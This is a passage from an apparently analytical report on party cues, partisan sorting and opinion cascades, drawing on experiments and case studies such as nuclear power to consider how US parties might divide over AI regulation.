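| Average support | November 2013 | June 2014 | October 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters for parties that backed a ban | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Voters for parties that opposed it | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The difference between the two groups grew from 0.20 to 0.26 as coverage increased, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. But party cues cannot easily explain why support also fell among voters whose parties favoured a ban. Nordø thinks the public criticism of the proposal persuaded people in both groups.

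After two weeks of heavy criticism, the Center Party withdrew its support for the national ban, defeating the proposal. Support for prohibiting begging then fell by 0.096 among its voters, but it also fell by 0.069 among voters for the two governing parties, which had not changed their position. The difference of 0.027 could easily be due to chance.

With only 71 Center Party voters in the comparison, Nordø could have missed a real effect. Her figures are compatible with both an extra fall of about 0.09 among those voters and no extra fall. Her question was also about begging in general. A Center Party supporter could reject this bill, as the party did, and still want to prohibit begging.

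### Why some studies find much larger effects

The results look further apart than they are because researchers use different scales. Tappin and Hewitt found a change of about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 8% of its range. Trump's liberal cues moved Republicans by 11% to 16% of the range in Barber and Pope's second study, and the adjusted difference between Norwegian voter groups grew by 6% of the range. Averages on different scales are only roughly comparable, but these are all moderate effects. The exception is Cohen's welfare experiment, which found a far larger effect.

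The students in Cohen's study read about unfamiliar programmes, and the party's position was obvious. Participants in Skytte's study read detailed descriptions of actual proposals, with the cues embedded in the text. If they already knew the parties' positions, they had less to learn from the cues. A small effect in an experiment therefore does not prove that a party never influenced its voters, since it may have done so before the experiment began.

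The Danish and Norwegian reversals are harder to reconcile. Both happened in real politics, but only the Danish parties clearly changed their supporters' views. Nemčok (2025) found that voters in Finland also adapted their views of welfare cuts to their party's line.

The most likely explanation is that the two cases differed in the issue and in who led the debate. Welfare reforms are complicated, and Danish leaders could argue that the financial crisis made them necessary. Most people can form an opinion on begging without a party's help, and Norwegians had already heard two weeks of criticism when the Center Party changed its position. The party may have been responding to the same shift in opinion that Nordø measured.

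### Party cues on AI risk

None of these studies was designed to test cues about AI risk, so applying their findings to it requires inference. The conditions also differ among AI policies, so a cue may be stronger on some than on others.

Party cues should have the most influence on technical and unfamiliar proposals, such as a rule requiring developers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A rule against chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves is much easier to judge without a party's guidance. Explaining who would gain or lose from a technical proposal could make voters less dependent on their party, but supporters and opponents would give different explanations. Supporters of the testing rule might say it protects the public, while opponents might say only the largest companies could afford to comply. These competing arguments can offset a cue but may not weaken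 it.

Direct experience probably weakens cues too, but only on the matters it concerns. Someone who has lost work to AI, or whose child spends hours talking to a chatbot, has reasons for an opinion that didn't come from a politician. Even so, many Danes followed their parties on cuts to their own benefits. Experience is also a poor guide to the largest risks, because a person who uses a chatbot every day learns little from it about whether people could lose control of a far more capable system.

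Growing personal concern about AI could strengthen some cues and weaken others. Republican politicians have usually been more reluctant than Democrats to regulate business, and the 2021 survey of state legislators found the same reluctance about AI. If Republican voters see opposing regulation as their party's normal position, Barber and Pope's results imply that those who care most about AI will be the quickest to follow a leader who opposes AI regulation and the slowest to follow one who supports it. But AI does not yet have such a clear ideological meaning for most people, and a Republican leader could present a rule as a matter of national security or protecting children. It is unclear how caring more about an issue affects Democrats' responses to cues.

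Most Republicans in the *Trump and AI* poll put safety ahead of innovation, and a Republican leader who opposed safety rules would be at odds with them. That distance should limit how far the leader could turn supporters against the rules. Peterson's findings suggest that the leader could still win some support for blocking a particular bill without changing voters' general preference for safety. But many respondents may not have thought about the choice before the poll, and a preference held that loosely would limit a leader less than the settled views that Peterson's argument assumes.

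If these inferences are right, a president's endorsement would widen the partisan gap more on testing rules for advanced models than on protections for children. Researchers could check this by showing voters a president's position on both policies, with and without a short description of the people each would affect.

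## How early signals decide which party takes which side

Neither party starts with a position on a new technology. If later speakers follow earlier ones, a few early statements could settle which party ends up favouring a policy, even when the opposite outcome was just as likely. Researchers can't tell from real issues whether this happens, because each issue divides the country only once. Macy and colleagues therefore ran the same debate several times with different people.

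### Ten separate worlds

Macy and colleagues ran two online experiments with 4,581 participants, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to ten "worlds" and asked them whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, including robot lawyers, cryptocurrencies, petrol engines and genetic information. People answered one after another. In eight worlds, each person first saw a message showing which party had been more likely to agree so far, coloured blue for Democrats and red for Republicans, and each answer updated the message for the next person. In the other two, people answered without knowing how anyone else had answered.

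The first experiment surveyed 2,271 people. In the two worlds without influence, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. Influence increased the average size of the partisan gap, regardless of direction, from about 10 points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party, and from 8 points to 21 among the rest.

The parties switched sides between worlds on 13 of the 20 statements. On the genetic information statement, for example, Democrats were more favourable in two worlds and Republicans in two others. For any two of the eight worlds, the chance that different parties were more favourable to a given statement averaged 49%, about the same as a coin toss.

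The first ten people to answer had a large influence on the result. Macy and colleagues measured this with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The gap between the parties among the first ten respondents predicted the gap among everyone who followed at r = 0.67. The lean in the worlds without influence predicted it at only 0.18. (Another passage in the article gives this second figure as 0.43, which is still lower than 0.67.) The first ten include about five people from each party, so one person's answer can move the early gap by 20 percentage points.

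Chance also determined which opinions went together. In two worlds, people who agreed with the statement about banning cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in 100 years, while in a third they tended to believe it would. An observer who saw only one world could easily have invented a principle to explain the connection.

### When the built-in lean wins

The second experiment, with 2,310 people, used the same statements but offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree with them. After seeing which party was ahead, participants chose an explanation for their own party's position (ideology, history or popularity), made a prediction and then gave their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected these changes to strengthen influence, but they weakened it. Participants' predictions went against the trend they had just seen 38% of the time. This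 time the lean in the uninfluenced worlds predicted the outcome better than the first ten respondents (0.69 against 0.42).

The most likely reason is that the explanation task made people think about what each party usually stands for. Macy and colleagues therefore conclude that sides are unpredictable only when social influence is stronger than a statement's own appeal to each party. In real politics, journalists and politicians constantly explain why a position suits a party, so chance probably matters less than it did in the survey.

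The way people learn about others' opinions matters too. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the survey version and two other experiments. They found that on 19 of Macy's 20 statements, the party less favourable without influence ended up more favourable in at least one world. Their count is higher than 13, probably because it includes very small leads.

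They attribute these reversals to a sudden jump in support when an option moves from just behind to just ahead. Macy's participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a one-point lead influenced them as much as a 50-point lead. In one of the other experiments, people answered seven questions, mostly about taste, and saw the exact number of previous votes for each option. The less appealing option lost every time, even when the researchers gave it a false head start of about 110 votes to 10.

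Across the three experiments, the jump was larger than the difference in appeal for 29 questions. The less appealing option finished ahead at least once on 28 of those questions, but on only 5 of the 26 where the jump was smaller.

Voters' situation is usually closer to that of Macy's participants. Readers who see a headline that Democrats support an AI bill learn which party is for it, but seldom how many Republicans agree.

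### A small model of the feedback

A short formula shows how influence and a built-in lean can combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real issue:

next gap = tanh(h + w × current gap)

The partisan gap is written as a fraction, so 0.10 means that support is 10 points higher among Democrats. The built-in lean, h, is roughly the gap that would appear if people knew nothing about the parties' positions. The strength of influence, w, sets how much the current gap affects the next one. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 100 points.

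Suppose an issue leans slightly towards Democratic support (h = 0.05) and influence is strong (w = 1.5). If early signals happen to put Republicans 5 points ahead, their lead shrinks to 2.5 points at the next step, because tanh(0.05 − 0.075) ≈ −0.025. The gap then moves to about 1, 7 and 15 points in the Democrats' direction and keeps growing. But if Republicans start 15 points ahead, their lead grows to about 17, 21 and 25 points, and the parties end up on opposite sides from the ones the lean favours. The tipping point is a Republican lead of about 10 points.

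| Influence (w) | Built-in lean (h) | Starting gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | −5 points | 88 points |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | −15 points | −83 points |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −80 points | 10 points |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −80 points | 93 points |

When w is below 1, each round passes on only part of the existing gap, so an early lead fades. With w = 0.5 and h = 0.05, every starting point leads to a gap of about 10 points. With w = 1.5, early signals can reverse the sides only if h is below about 0.21. Above that, the built-in lean always determines the sides in the end. Gelastopoulos and colleagues analyse the same curve in different notation and find almost the same threshold.

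The formula exaggerates how far the parties separate because its influence term keeps growing as the gap widens. In Macy's survey, influence depended only on which party was ahead, and the gaps averaged 20 to 30 points. Because the size of the lead didn't matter, reversing the sides also took less in the survey than in the formula. A party could keep any lead, however small, as long as influence was stronger than the lean.

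### Dislike of the other party

In Macy's experiments, a Republican could have rejected a Democratic-leaning statement out of loyalty to Republicans or dislike of Democrats. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, separates these motives in a mathematical model where each person chooses yes or no. People move towards their own party's choices with strength α and away from the other party's with strength β.

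Suppose two parties are the same size, their members can all see one another's choices, and a policy starts out equally popular in both. If α is larger than β, everyone eventually adopts whichever choice was more popular at the start. If β is larger, the parties can't agree. Each party first splits evenly, and then any small disturbance can push the two parties to opposite sides.

When one party is larger, agreement also requires that the parties not differ too much in size:

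β/α < r/(1 − r) < α/β

Here r is one party's share of the population. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.5, if the larger party has more than 1.4 times as many members as the smaller, it adopts the choice that was popular at first and the smaller party adopts the opposite.

For both parties to end up favouring a safety rule, they must also start with similar levels of support for it. Suppose the parties are equal in size, α and β are as before, and 70% of Republicans favour the rule at the start. Both parties end up in favour only if Democratic support starts between about 64% and 78%. If it starts at 85%, the Democratic majority is large enough to turn Republicans against the rule, even though most of them favoured it at first.

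This model therefore allows lasting agreement, whereas the simple formula does not when w is above 1, because even a tiny gap then grows. It also implies that hearing more from the other party can prevent agreement. With the same α and β, agreement becomes impossible if only 40% of the choices people see come from their own party, because the pull of their own side falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the push from the other rises to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

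The evidence for the model is limited. Simulations on real friendship networks from Facebook and Brightkite, another social network, gave results close to those of the equations, but the people's choices were also simulated. The model also assumes that people ignore what a policy would do. Experiments with real voters don't settle whether α or β is larger, because Public First's poll and Nicholson's study suggest opposite answers.

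### Real leaders, interests and events

Macy's early respondents were anonymous members of the public who answered in random order. In politics, leaders and organised groups usually speak first, and their signals are rarely random. If Bawn and colleagues are right that parties take up issues for the groups that support them, early signals will usually match the built-in lean, and reversals will be rarer than in the survey.

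A president's personal view is more a matter of chance. It can depend on who won a close election or which adviser was in the room, and it reaches far more people than an ordinary citizen's opinion. *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (2021), a mathematical study of opinion in networks, cites Macy's experiment and finds that the outcome depends more on where the first speakers are in the network than on people's predispositions.

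Macy and colleagues also left out news coverage, advertising, campaigns and conversation between participants, all of which they expected to strengthen influence. Real events could strengthen or weaken it. An AI accident or a wave of layoffs would give people in both parties a reason to change their minds, regardless of who spoke first. Each world had only about 230 participants, and the worlds might have converged in a longer experiment, although they showed no sign of doing so.

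The experiments show that chance can determine which party takes which side of an unfamiliar issue, but not how often this has happened in American politics.

### Whether a partisan split over AI is avoidable

Some AI safety advocates think AI will divide the parties once enough voters care about it, whatever the advocates do. They argue that a system with two parties and competitive primaries turns nearly every prominent issue into a party fight. They advise delaying public attention and relying on "Secret Congress".

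That advice may already be out of date. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 56% of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In July, far fewer had named AI as the country's biggest issue, but that question allowed only one answer.

Others think early choices can prevent a split. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, describes agreement between the parties as an "unstable equilibrium" that people can maintain with continuous effort. It urges safety organisations to stay out of unrelated political disputes, make almost no endorsements and build support among politicians on both sides. Some commenters disagreed. One argued that the left had already chosen to oppose AI and that safety advocates should have joined it.

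These positions mix up whether the parties will divide with which side each will take, and the formula helps to separate the two questions. If w is above 1, the parties will eventually divide unless someone keeps intervening, but early signals may still decide which party takes which side. The sides are predictable only if h is also large. Greater salience could plausibly raise w, because more voters would learn where the parties stand. But the bipartisan vote to force the sale of TikTok shows that a prominent technology issue does not always become partisan.

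The formula also shows why a smaller push would be enough early on. With w = 1.5 and h = 0.05, a push of 0.05 against the lean in every round keeps the gap at zero. Once the gap has grown to 27 points, returning it to zero takes a push of about 0.46, roughly nine times as large.

An experiment on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, provides some evidence that the timing of party signals matters. In *Preempting polarization*, Kashner and Stalinski (2024) gave 851 Republicans the same two sets of material in different orders. One set showed that Democrats supported net neutrality and Republicans opposed it. The other contained videos arguing for and against it, after which participants had to explain in at least 20 words which argument convinced them.

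Participants then divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. Those who saw the arguments first gave 21.6% of the bonus, while those who first learned the parties' positions gave 14.7%. The difference is less than four cents, but it suggests that people follow party cues less closely once they have formed their own opinion. In a follow-up that most participants took about a month later, support for net neutrality was still higher among those who had seen the arguments first.

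The order made no significant difference to donations when Kashner and Stalinski repeated the experiment with 841 Democrats. Democrats may find it harder to go against their party, or may have had less room to change their views because most already favoured net neutrality. Learning that their party supported the policy may also have made a donation seem less necessary. On AI, early information might therefore affect one party's voters more than the other's. Few voters will watch balanced videos and write about them before they hear from a politician, so the effect would probably be smaller outside an experiment.

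### How strongly AI already leans towards one side

The main reason to expect a large h is that the parties already differ over business and regulation. The technology writers Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), say that Republicans have cast doubt on any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats have emphasised consumer protection and the dangers of corporate power. They see this as a continuation of the parties' historical positions on technology. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, predicts a similar split based on the parties' coalitions, with Democrats campaigning against AI and big technology companies over jobs and Republicans defending the economic results.

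Other evidence suggests that h is small. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that AI cuts across the existing party divide and splits both coalitions. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reports that large majorities of both parties' voters want tougher rules.

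Support for regulating AI can lean towards one party even if concern about AI does not. *Both parties agree on AI just not why*, a compilation of polls by the consultancy Penta Group, reports a 12-point difference between the parties in support for requiring a safety review before companies release new models.

If all 12 points are a built-in lean towards Democratic support and w = 1.5, the lean is too small to guarantee that Democrats become the party of regulation, but Republicans would need an early lead of about 25 points to take that side instead. The 2021 survey of state legislators found a larger difference, 29 points, on formal regulation. A built-in lean of that size would be above the threshold, so Democrats would become the party of regulation from any starting point. If w were 2, the threshold would rise to about 0.53, and neither lean would guarantee that result.

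Both figures are imperfect measures of h. By 2026, voters had heard several years of statements about AI from politicians, so party cues may account for some of the 12 points. The legislators answered before ChatGPT existed, but they were a small sample, and of politicians rather than ordinary voters. Asking ordinary voters about AI proposals so new that no politician had yet taken a side would give a better estimate.

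## How voters sort after leaders divide

Once party leaders have taken opposite sides on an issue, voters' opinions and parties can come to match in three ways. Some people change their opinion (conversion), and others change their party (party switching). The match can also improve without anyone changing, as older voters whose opinions did not fit their party die and younger voters whose opinions do fit take their place (replacement).

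Whether voters change their views or their party matters to politicians. A party keeps its supporters if they adopt its position on the issue. If voters switch parties instead, it loses some supporters and gains others, who then vote in its primaries and may want different things on other issues too.

### Why one survey cannot show the route

Suppose again that each party has 100 voters, 60 of whom favour a rule requiring safety tests for AI systems. If 20 Democrats who opposed the rule come to favour it, and 20 Republicans who favoured it come to oppose it, support becomes 80% among Democrats and 40% among Republicans. The same percentages result if nobody changes their mind about the rule, but 20 Democrats who oppose it become Republicans and 20 Republicans who favour it become Democrats. Replacement can also produce these percentages.

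| Route | What happens | Democratic support | Republican support | What repeated interviews with the same people show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 20 people in each party change their opinion | 80% | 40% | New opinions, same parties |
| Party switching | 20 people leave each party for the other | 80% | 40% | Same opinions, new parties |
| Replacement | 20 older voters in each party die, and 20 younger ones with the opposite opinion join | 80% | 40% | No change among the survivors |

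A poll taken afterwards would look the same in every row, and so would a series of polls that each sampled different people. To separate conversion from switching, researchers need a panel survey, in which they interview the same people repeatedly. Even a panel doesn't show replacement directly, so researchers compare people born at different times.

Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses the 1948 presidential election to show why it is hard to tell whether voters choose leaders for their policies or adopt the policies of leaders they already like. President Truman, a Democrat, had opposed a law restricting labour unions, and his Republican opponent, Thomas Dewey, had supported it. In an October survey, about 60% of people who thought unions were doing a fine job planned to vote for Truman, compared with less than 30% of those who wanted no unions at all. Union supporters may have chosen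 Truman because of his policy, or people who already liked him, perhaps because the economy was growing, may have adopted his view of unions. The survey result would have been the same in either case.

### Choosing a politician or adopting a policy

Lenz measured people's policy views before a campaign or other upheaval and interviewed the same people again afterwards. If voters choose politicians by policy, people who already agreed with a candidate should become more supportive of that candidate once the issue becomes prominent. If voters instead take their policy views from politicians, the candidate's existing supporters should move towards the candidate's position.

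He applied this test to American presidential elections between 1948 and 2008 and to elections in other countries, including Britain and the Netherlands. Voters rarely switched their support to a politician who shared their policy views, even when they knew where the candidates stood. More often they adopted the policy views of a politician they already liked, sometimes knowing little about that politician's wider ideology. They did respond to performance, supporting leaders who they thought had managed the economy well or won a war.

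These results also cast doubt on the older view that campaigns make the issues they emphasise count for more in voters' choices. Researchers had often drawn this conclusion after finding that voters' opinions on an issue matched their choice of candidate more closely once a campaign had emphasised it. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) used panel data to re-examine four such cases. As its title suggests, opinions and choices can also come to match more closely because voters learn the candidates' positions and adjust their own.

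Lenz allows an exception for some voters who care deeply about policy. They seem to choose their candidate before the campaign starts, according to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), his university's summary of the book. A panel survey that begins a few months before an election would show no change in these voters, even though an issue may have decided their party years earlier. Lenz's findings are therefore much stronger evidence about campaigns than about slow changes in who belongs to each party.

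Tesler (2015) argues in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* that the effect of more attention to an issue depends on whether people's opinions on it are settled. Settled opinions should count for more in how people judge politicians, while unsettled ones should change to fit older loyalties such as party or religion, which is conversion. Few voters can have settled opinions on testing rules for advanced AI, so on Tesler's account a party split over such rules should at first produce mostly conversion.

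### Levendusky's evidence for conversion

Levendusky argues in *The Partisan Sort* that voters sort because party leaders move apart, which requires voters to notice the difference. Over time, the share of Americans who see important differences between the parties has correlated at 0.89 with the distance between the parties in the House of Representatives. Two trends that both rise over several decades will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so his panel results are more informative. In several panels, people who knew that the parties' leaders differed were more likely to sort.

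Levendusky's *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009) also reports that most people who sorted kept their party. Among people whose party came to match their description of themselves as liberal or conservative between 1994 and 1996, 75% had changed only the description, 9% only their party and 16% both. He found a similar pattern on most specific issues among people who had initially disagreed with their party's leaders. On government services and spending, 35% of these people kept their party and moved towards its position between 1992 and 1994.

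Some of that movement is probably noise, because people answer the same question slightly differently from one interview to the next. On every issue, at least 15% of those who disagreed with their party appeared to move further out of line with it. Highton and Kam (2011), in *The Long-Term Dynamics of Partisanship and Issue Orientations*, point out that Levendusky did not correct for this noise. If people report their party more consistently than their opinions, uncorrected noise makes conversion look more common than it is. However, Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey did correct for it, and they also found that party usually influenced opinion more than the reverse over four-year periods.

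Levendusky found two issues on which voters resisted sorting. People who disagreed with their party on abortion most often changed neither their opinion nor their party. Democrats responded similarly in the 1970s to busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools racially. The party's 1972 platform supported busing, but 71% of Democrats gave the survey's most conservative answer, that children should stay in neighbourhood schools. Both issues were emotional and easy to understand. Democratic leaders were also divided on busing, so Democrats who opposed it could find prominent Democrats who agreed with them.

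### An experiment on clearer positions

Leaders often change how they talk about issues as they move apart, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the distance between them. Levendusky therefore ran an experiment with 1,763 Americans who identified with or leaned towards a party. *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2010) reports the results. The experiment covered five fairly obscure issues, including deregulating electricity and moving air traffic controllers to private employers. He chose them partly because they resemble new issues, on which most people don't yet know where the parties stand.

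A control group read only a short description of each issue. Other participants also saw a chart of where members of Congress stood. A polarized version of the chart showed the parties as two compact groups far apart, and a moderate version showed them as two looser groups that overlapped. Each party leaned the same way in both versions, so only the clarity of the division differed. About 49% of people who saw the polarized chart said the parties' positions were very different, compared with 24% of those who saw the moderate one.

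People who saw the polarized chart were 4% to 5% more likely to follow their party on a given issue. They were also 31% more likely, in relative terms, to follow it on both issues in a pair. The average correlation between their positions on different issues was 0.36, compared with 0.29 in the moderate group, which saw a blurred division, and 0.30 in the control group, which saw no party positions. The blurred division therefore had about as little effect as showing no positions.

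Levendusky calls the effect small and plausibly attributes this to the charts, which differed only in where they placed some legislators, whereas real parties announce their positions loudly and repeatedly. But his measure may exaggerate how many people changed sides. He counted participants as following their party only if they "strongly" favoured or opposed a policy, which was the most common position among legislators in the polarized chart but not in the moderate one. Some participants who already agreed with their party may have copied only the strength of its position.

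### Abortion and the slower route

Abortion is the best-studied case in which many people changed party because of an issue. In *Do Abortion Attitudes Lead to Party Switching?*, Killian and Wilcox (2008) summarise the sequence that Greg Adams described in 1997. Activists used party nominations to replace moderates with candidates with more extreme positions. Members of Congress then voted increasingly along party lines, and the public followed. Republicans were slightly more favourable to legal abortion than Democrats in the 1970s, when the correlation between party and opinion was 0.07. In 2004 the correlation was −0.24, and Democrats were clearly more favourable.

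Voters sorted on abortion both by changing party and by changing their views. In a panel from 1992 to 1996, Carsey and Layman found that people who considered abortion important tended to adjust their party to fit their view, while those who considered it less important tended to adopt their party's view. The shifts in party over those years were small. On a seven-point party scale, people who thought abortion should never be legal moved only 0.3 points further towards the Republicans than people who thought it should always be legal.

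Killian and Wilcox counted people who switched from one party to the other. In surveys covering one to four years, opponents of legal abortion were on average 10.8 percentage points more likely than its supporters to leave the Democrats for the Republicans. Supporters of legal abortion seldom left the Republicans over such short periods, perhaps because the Supreme Court was still protecting abortion rights.

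Views on abortion predicted who would leave each party. Killian and Wilcox used a panel survey of the high school class of 1965, whose members were interviewed in 1982 and 1997. They estimated that a white, liberal woman outside the South who weakly identified as a Democrat and supported legal abortion had a 5.7% chance of becoming a Republican. The chance was 12.2% if she opposed legal abortion, and 33.8% if she was also conservative rather than liberal. Among conservative Republican men outside the South, supporting legal abortion raised the estimated chance of becoming a Democrat from 3.3% to 10.2%.

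Highton and Kam used the same panel to compare two periods, testing whether people's party at the start of each predicted how their opinions later changed, and whether their opinions at the start predicted how their party changed. The figures below come from their analysis of seven policy questions, on subjects such as race, jobs and school prayer. Each shows how far party or opinion moves, in standard deviations, when the other starts one standard deviation higher.

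| Period | Effect of party on later opinions | Effect of opinions on later party |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1982 | 0.114 | −0.005 |
| 1982–1997 | −0.052 | 0.195 |

The two figures close to zero are not statistically significant. Party therefore shaped opinion in the 1970s, but opinion shaped party in the 1980s and 1990s, when the parties in Congress were moving apart faster. Highton and Kam suggest that this change in context explains the reversal. The average number of issue-related reasons Americans gave for liking or disliking the parties also rose, from just under two in 1972 to almost three in 2000.

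This seems to contradict Levendusky, who found mostly conversion in the 1990s. Errors in the survey answers may explain some of the difference, but the length of time the surveys covered probably matters more. A person can adopt a party's view in a few weeks, while leaving a party may take years of disagreement. Clear differences between leaders can also encourage both kinds of change, because voters who notice the disagreement learn which opinion goes with which party.

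Most people did neither. Erikson (2024), in *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice*, used the same panel and found that switching was concentrated among voters engaged with political ideas, especially women, while most of the less engaged showed little realignment. The long-run evidence for switching rests heavily on several hundred people of one age, and on an issue about which unusually many Americans had firm opinions.

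Replacement is harder to measure. *Deceptively Stable?* (2024) finds that demographic change and changes of opinion have offset each other on abortion, so overall support has held steady even as party has become a stronger predictor of people's views. Zingher (2018) attributes part of the parties' realignment to moderate and conservative white voters leaving the Democrats, and part to the growing share of ethnic and racial minorities in the electorate. That growth could change a party's average opinion even if no voter changed party or opinion.

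### From weeks to decades

Voters sort fastest after a well-known leader reverses position. In Denmark, supporters adopted one of their parties' new welfare positions in less than two months. American Republicans turned against free trade during the 2016 campaign after years of supporting it, according to LSE (2020). Cambridge University Press' *How do voters form their political preferences?* (2023) attributes the change to Donald Trump, who told voters that countries such as China and Mexico were taking advantage of them. Some opponents of free trade may also have joined the party that year, but that alone could hardly have changed Republican opinion so quickly.

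On race, votes in Congress preceded changes in voters' alignment by about two to four years. On abortion, the estimated lag depends on which leaders one counts. Fiorina's dates for convention delegates and ordinary partisans imply a lag of about 20 years. Killian and Wilcox date the leaders' polarization from the mid-1980s, which would make the lag less than ten years.

### What makes sorting last

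Sorting can persist because leaders and voters are penalised for departing from their party's side, which is called lock-in. Politicians face much of that penalty in primaries. In the example of the AI testing rule, 60 of the 100 Republican voters at first agreed with a Republican candidate who favoured the rule, but only 40 did by the end. If such candidates lose or stop running, Republican voters hear fewer Republicans defend the rule, and the party's position becomes even clearer. Activists can speed this up, as they did on abortion, because they take part in nominations more than most voters do.

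According to Fiorina, the result is that the middle still exists but neither party welcomes it. He adds that ordinary partisans are much less sorted than politicians and activists. In 2016, Republican primary voters chose a presidential candidate whose ideology Fiorina calls "at best muddled". Primary voters may therefore punish an obscure legislator for departing from the party's position, but accept the same departure from a leader they already like.

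Sorting also strengthens people's attachment to their party. In Levendusky's panels, people who sorted came to like their own party more and the other party less, while people who remained unsorted showed no systematic change. Mason (2015) argues that political identities grow stronger when party and ideology align, so Americans can agree on many policies and still be bitterly divided. Changing party then means leaving a group they feel they belong to.

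Voters are also less likely to leave a party when they share its positions on other issues. *Party hacks and true believers* studied people whose views on abortion in 1982 affected which party they voted for in 1996. It found that voting for that party substantially affected their political, social and economic attitudes in 1997. A person could therefore join the Republicans over abortion and later adopt the party's position on taxes. If abortion then became less important to them, their views on taxes would still give them a reason to stay.

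### Whether sorting can reverse

Parties can reverse their positions even after decades, as they did on race and free trade. But parties that swap sides may be as far apart as before.

There is much less evidence that a partisan gap closes while leaders are still divided. On abortion, *Deceptively Stable?* finds that party has become a better predictor of opinion among both Democrats and Republicans. A gap could narrow if one party's leaders moved towards the other party's position and their voters followed, as many Republicans followed Trump in Barber and Pope's experiments.

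How voters sorted probably affects how easily leaders can reverse the division. Voters who adopted their party's position can adopt a new one when the party changes, provided they have not come to care much about the issue. Those who joined a party because of the issue have more reason to resist a reversal or leave. If the parties divided over AI rules mainly through this first kind of sorting, called conversion, a popular president could still narrow the gap by changing position. That would be harder once either party had recruited voters and activists over the issue.

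## Which earlier technologies became partisan, and which did not

Climate change is the best-known technical subject to divide American voters by party. Nuclear power, a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, the response to Covid-19, genetically modified food and electric cars have had more varied histories. Comparing them requires knowing who spoke first on each, whether party leaders took opposite sides, which groups had a stake, and when and how far voters divided.

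### Nuclear power

Both parties promoted nuclear power at first. President Eisenhower, a Republican, launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, and Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors faster. Environmental groups turned against the technology in the 1970s, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania drew national attention to its risks. In their 1980 platforms, Democrats proposed to retire nuclear plants as other fuels became available, while Republicans proposed to speed up their use. The division among voters stayed moderate, perhaps partly because the Democratic coalition also included building unions whose members worked on the plants.

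Republicans favour nuclear power more than Democrats do, but the gap varies with the question asked. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) and *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), and from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) gives Pew's numbers for 2016.

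| Question | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) | 2016 | 51% | 38% | 13 points |
| | 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| | 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew) | 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 points |
| | 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
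| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 2026 | 52% | 42% | 10 points |

Pew's surveys show the partisan gap holding steady or growing, although people often describe it as narrowing. It did narrow on Gallup's question about emphasis, where Democratic support rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026 and Republican support rose more slowly. Gallup (2026) interviewed only about 1,000 adults, so chance could explain a change of a few points in the gap.

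Support for nuclear power has risen in both parties, and it now divides them less than any other energy source in these surveys, partly because the others divide them so much. In Gallup's 2026 poll, the partisan gap was 59 points for wind and 49 for solar. Pew found that the share of Republicans who wanted the country to put renewable energy ahead of fossil fuels fell from 65% in 2020 to 28% in 2026. Nuclear power also divides men from women more than it divides the parties. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants.

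Leaders of both parties now support nuclear expansion. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) reports that President Trump issued four executive orders to promote it and that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, wants new plants in her state. It also reports that the issue still divides Democrats. Zaller's model predicts that support will rise among both parties' voters when their leaders agree. Higher electricity prices alone could have had the same effect.

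### The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines

The human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted infection and the main cause of cervical cancer. In 2006 federal regulators approved Gardasil, an HPV vaccine made by the drug company Merck, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of states then considered bills to require it for school attendance, and all but one rejected them.

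Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame much of the conflict over the HPV vaccine on how Merck introduced it. The company asked for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for serious diseases such as cervical cancer, so the vaccine was at first limited to girls. Newspapers and magazines soon asked whether it would encourage promiscuity.

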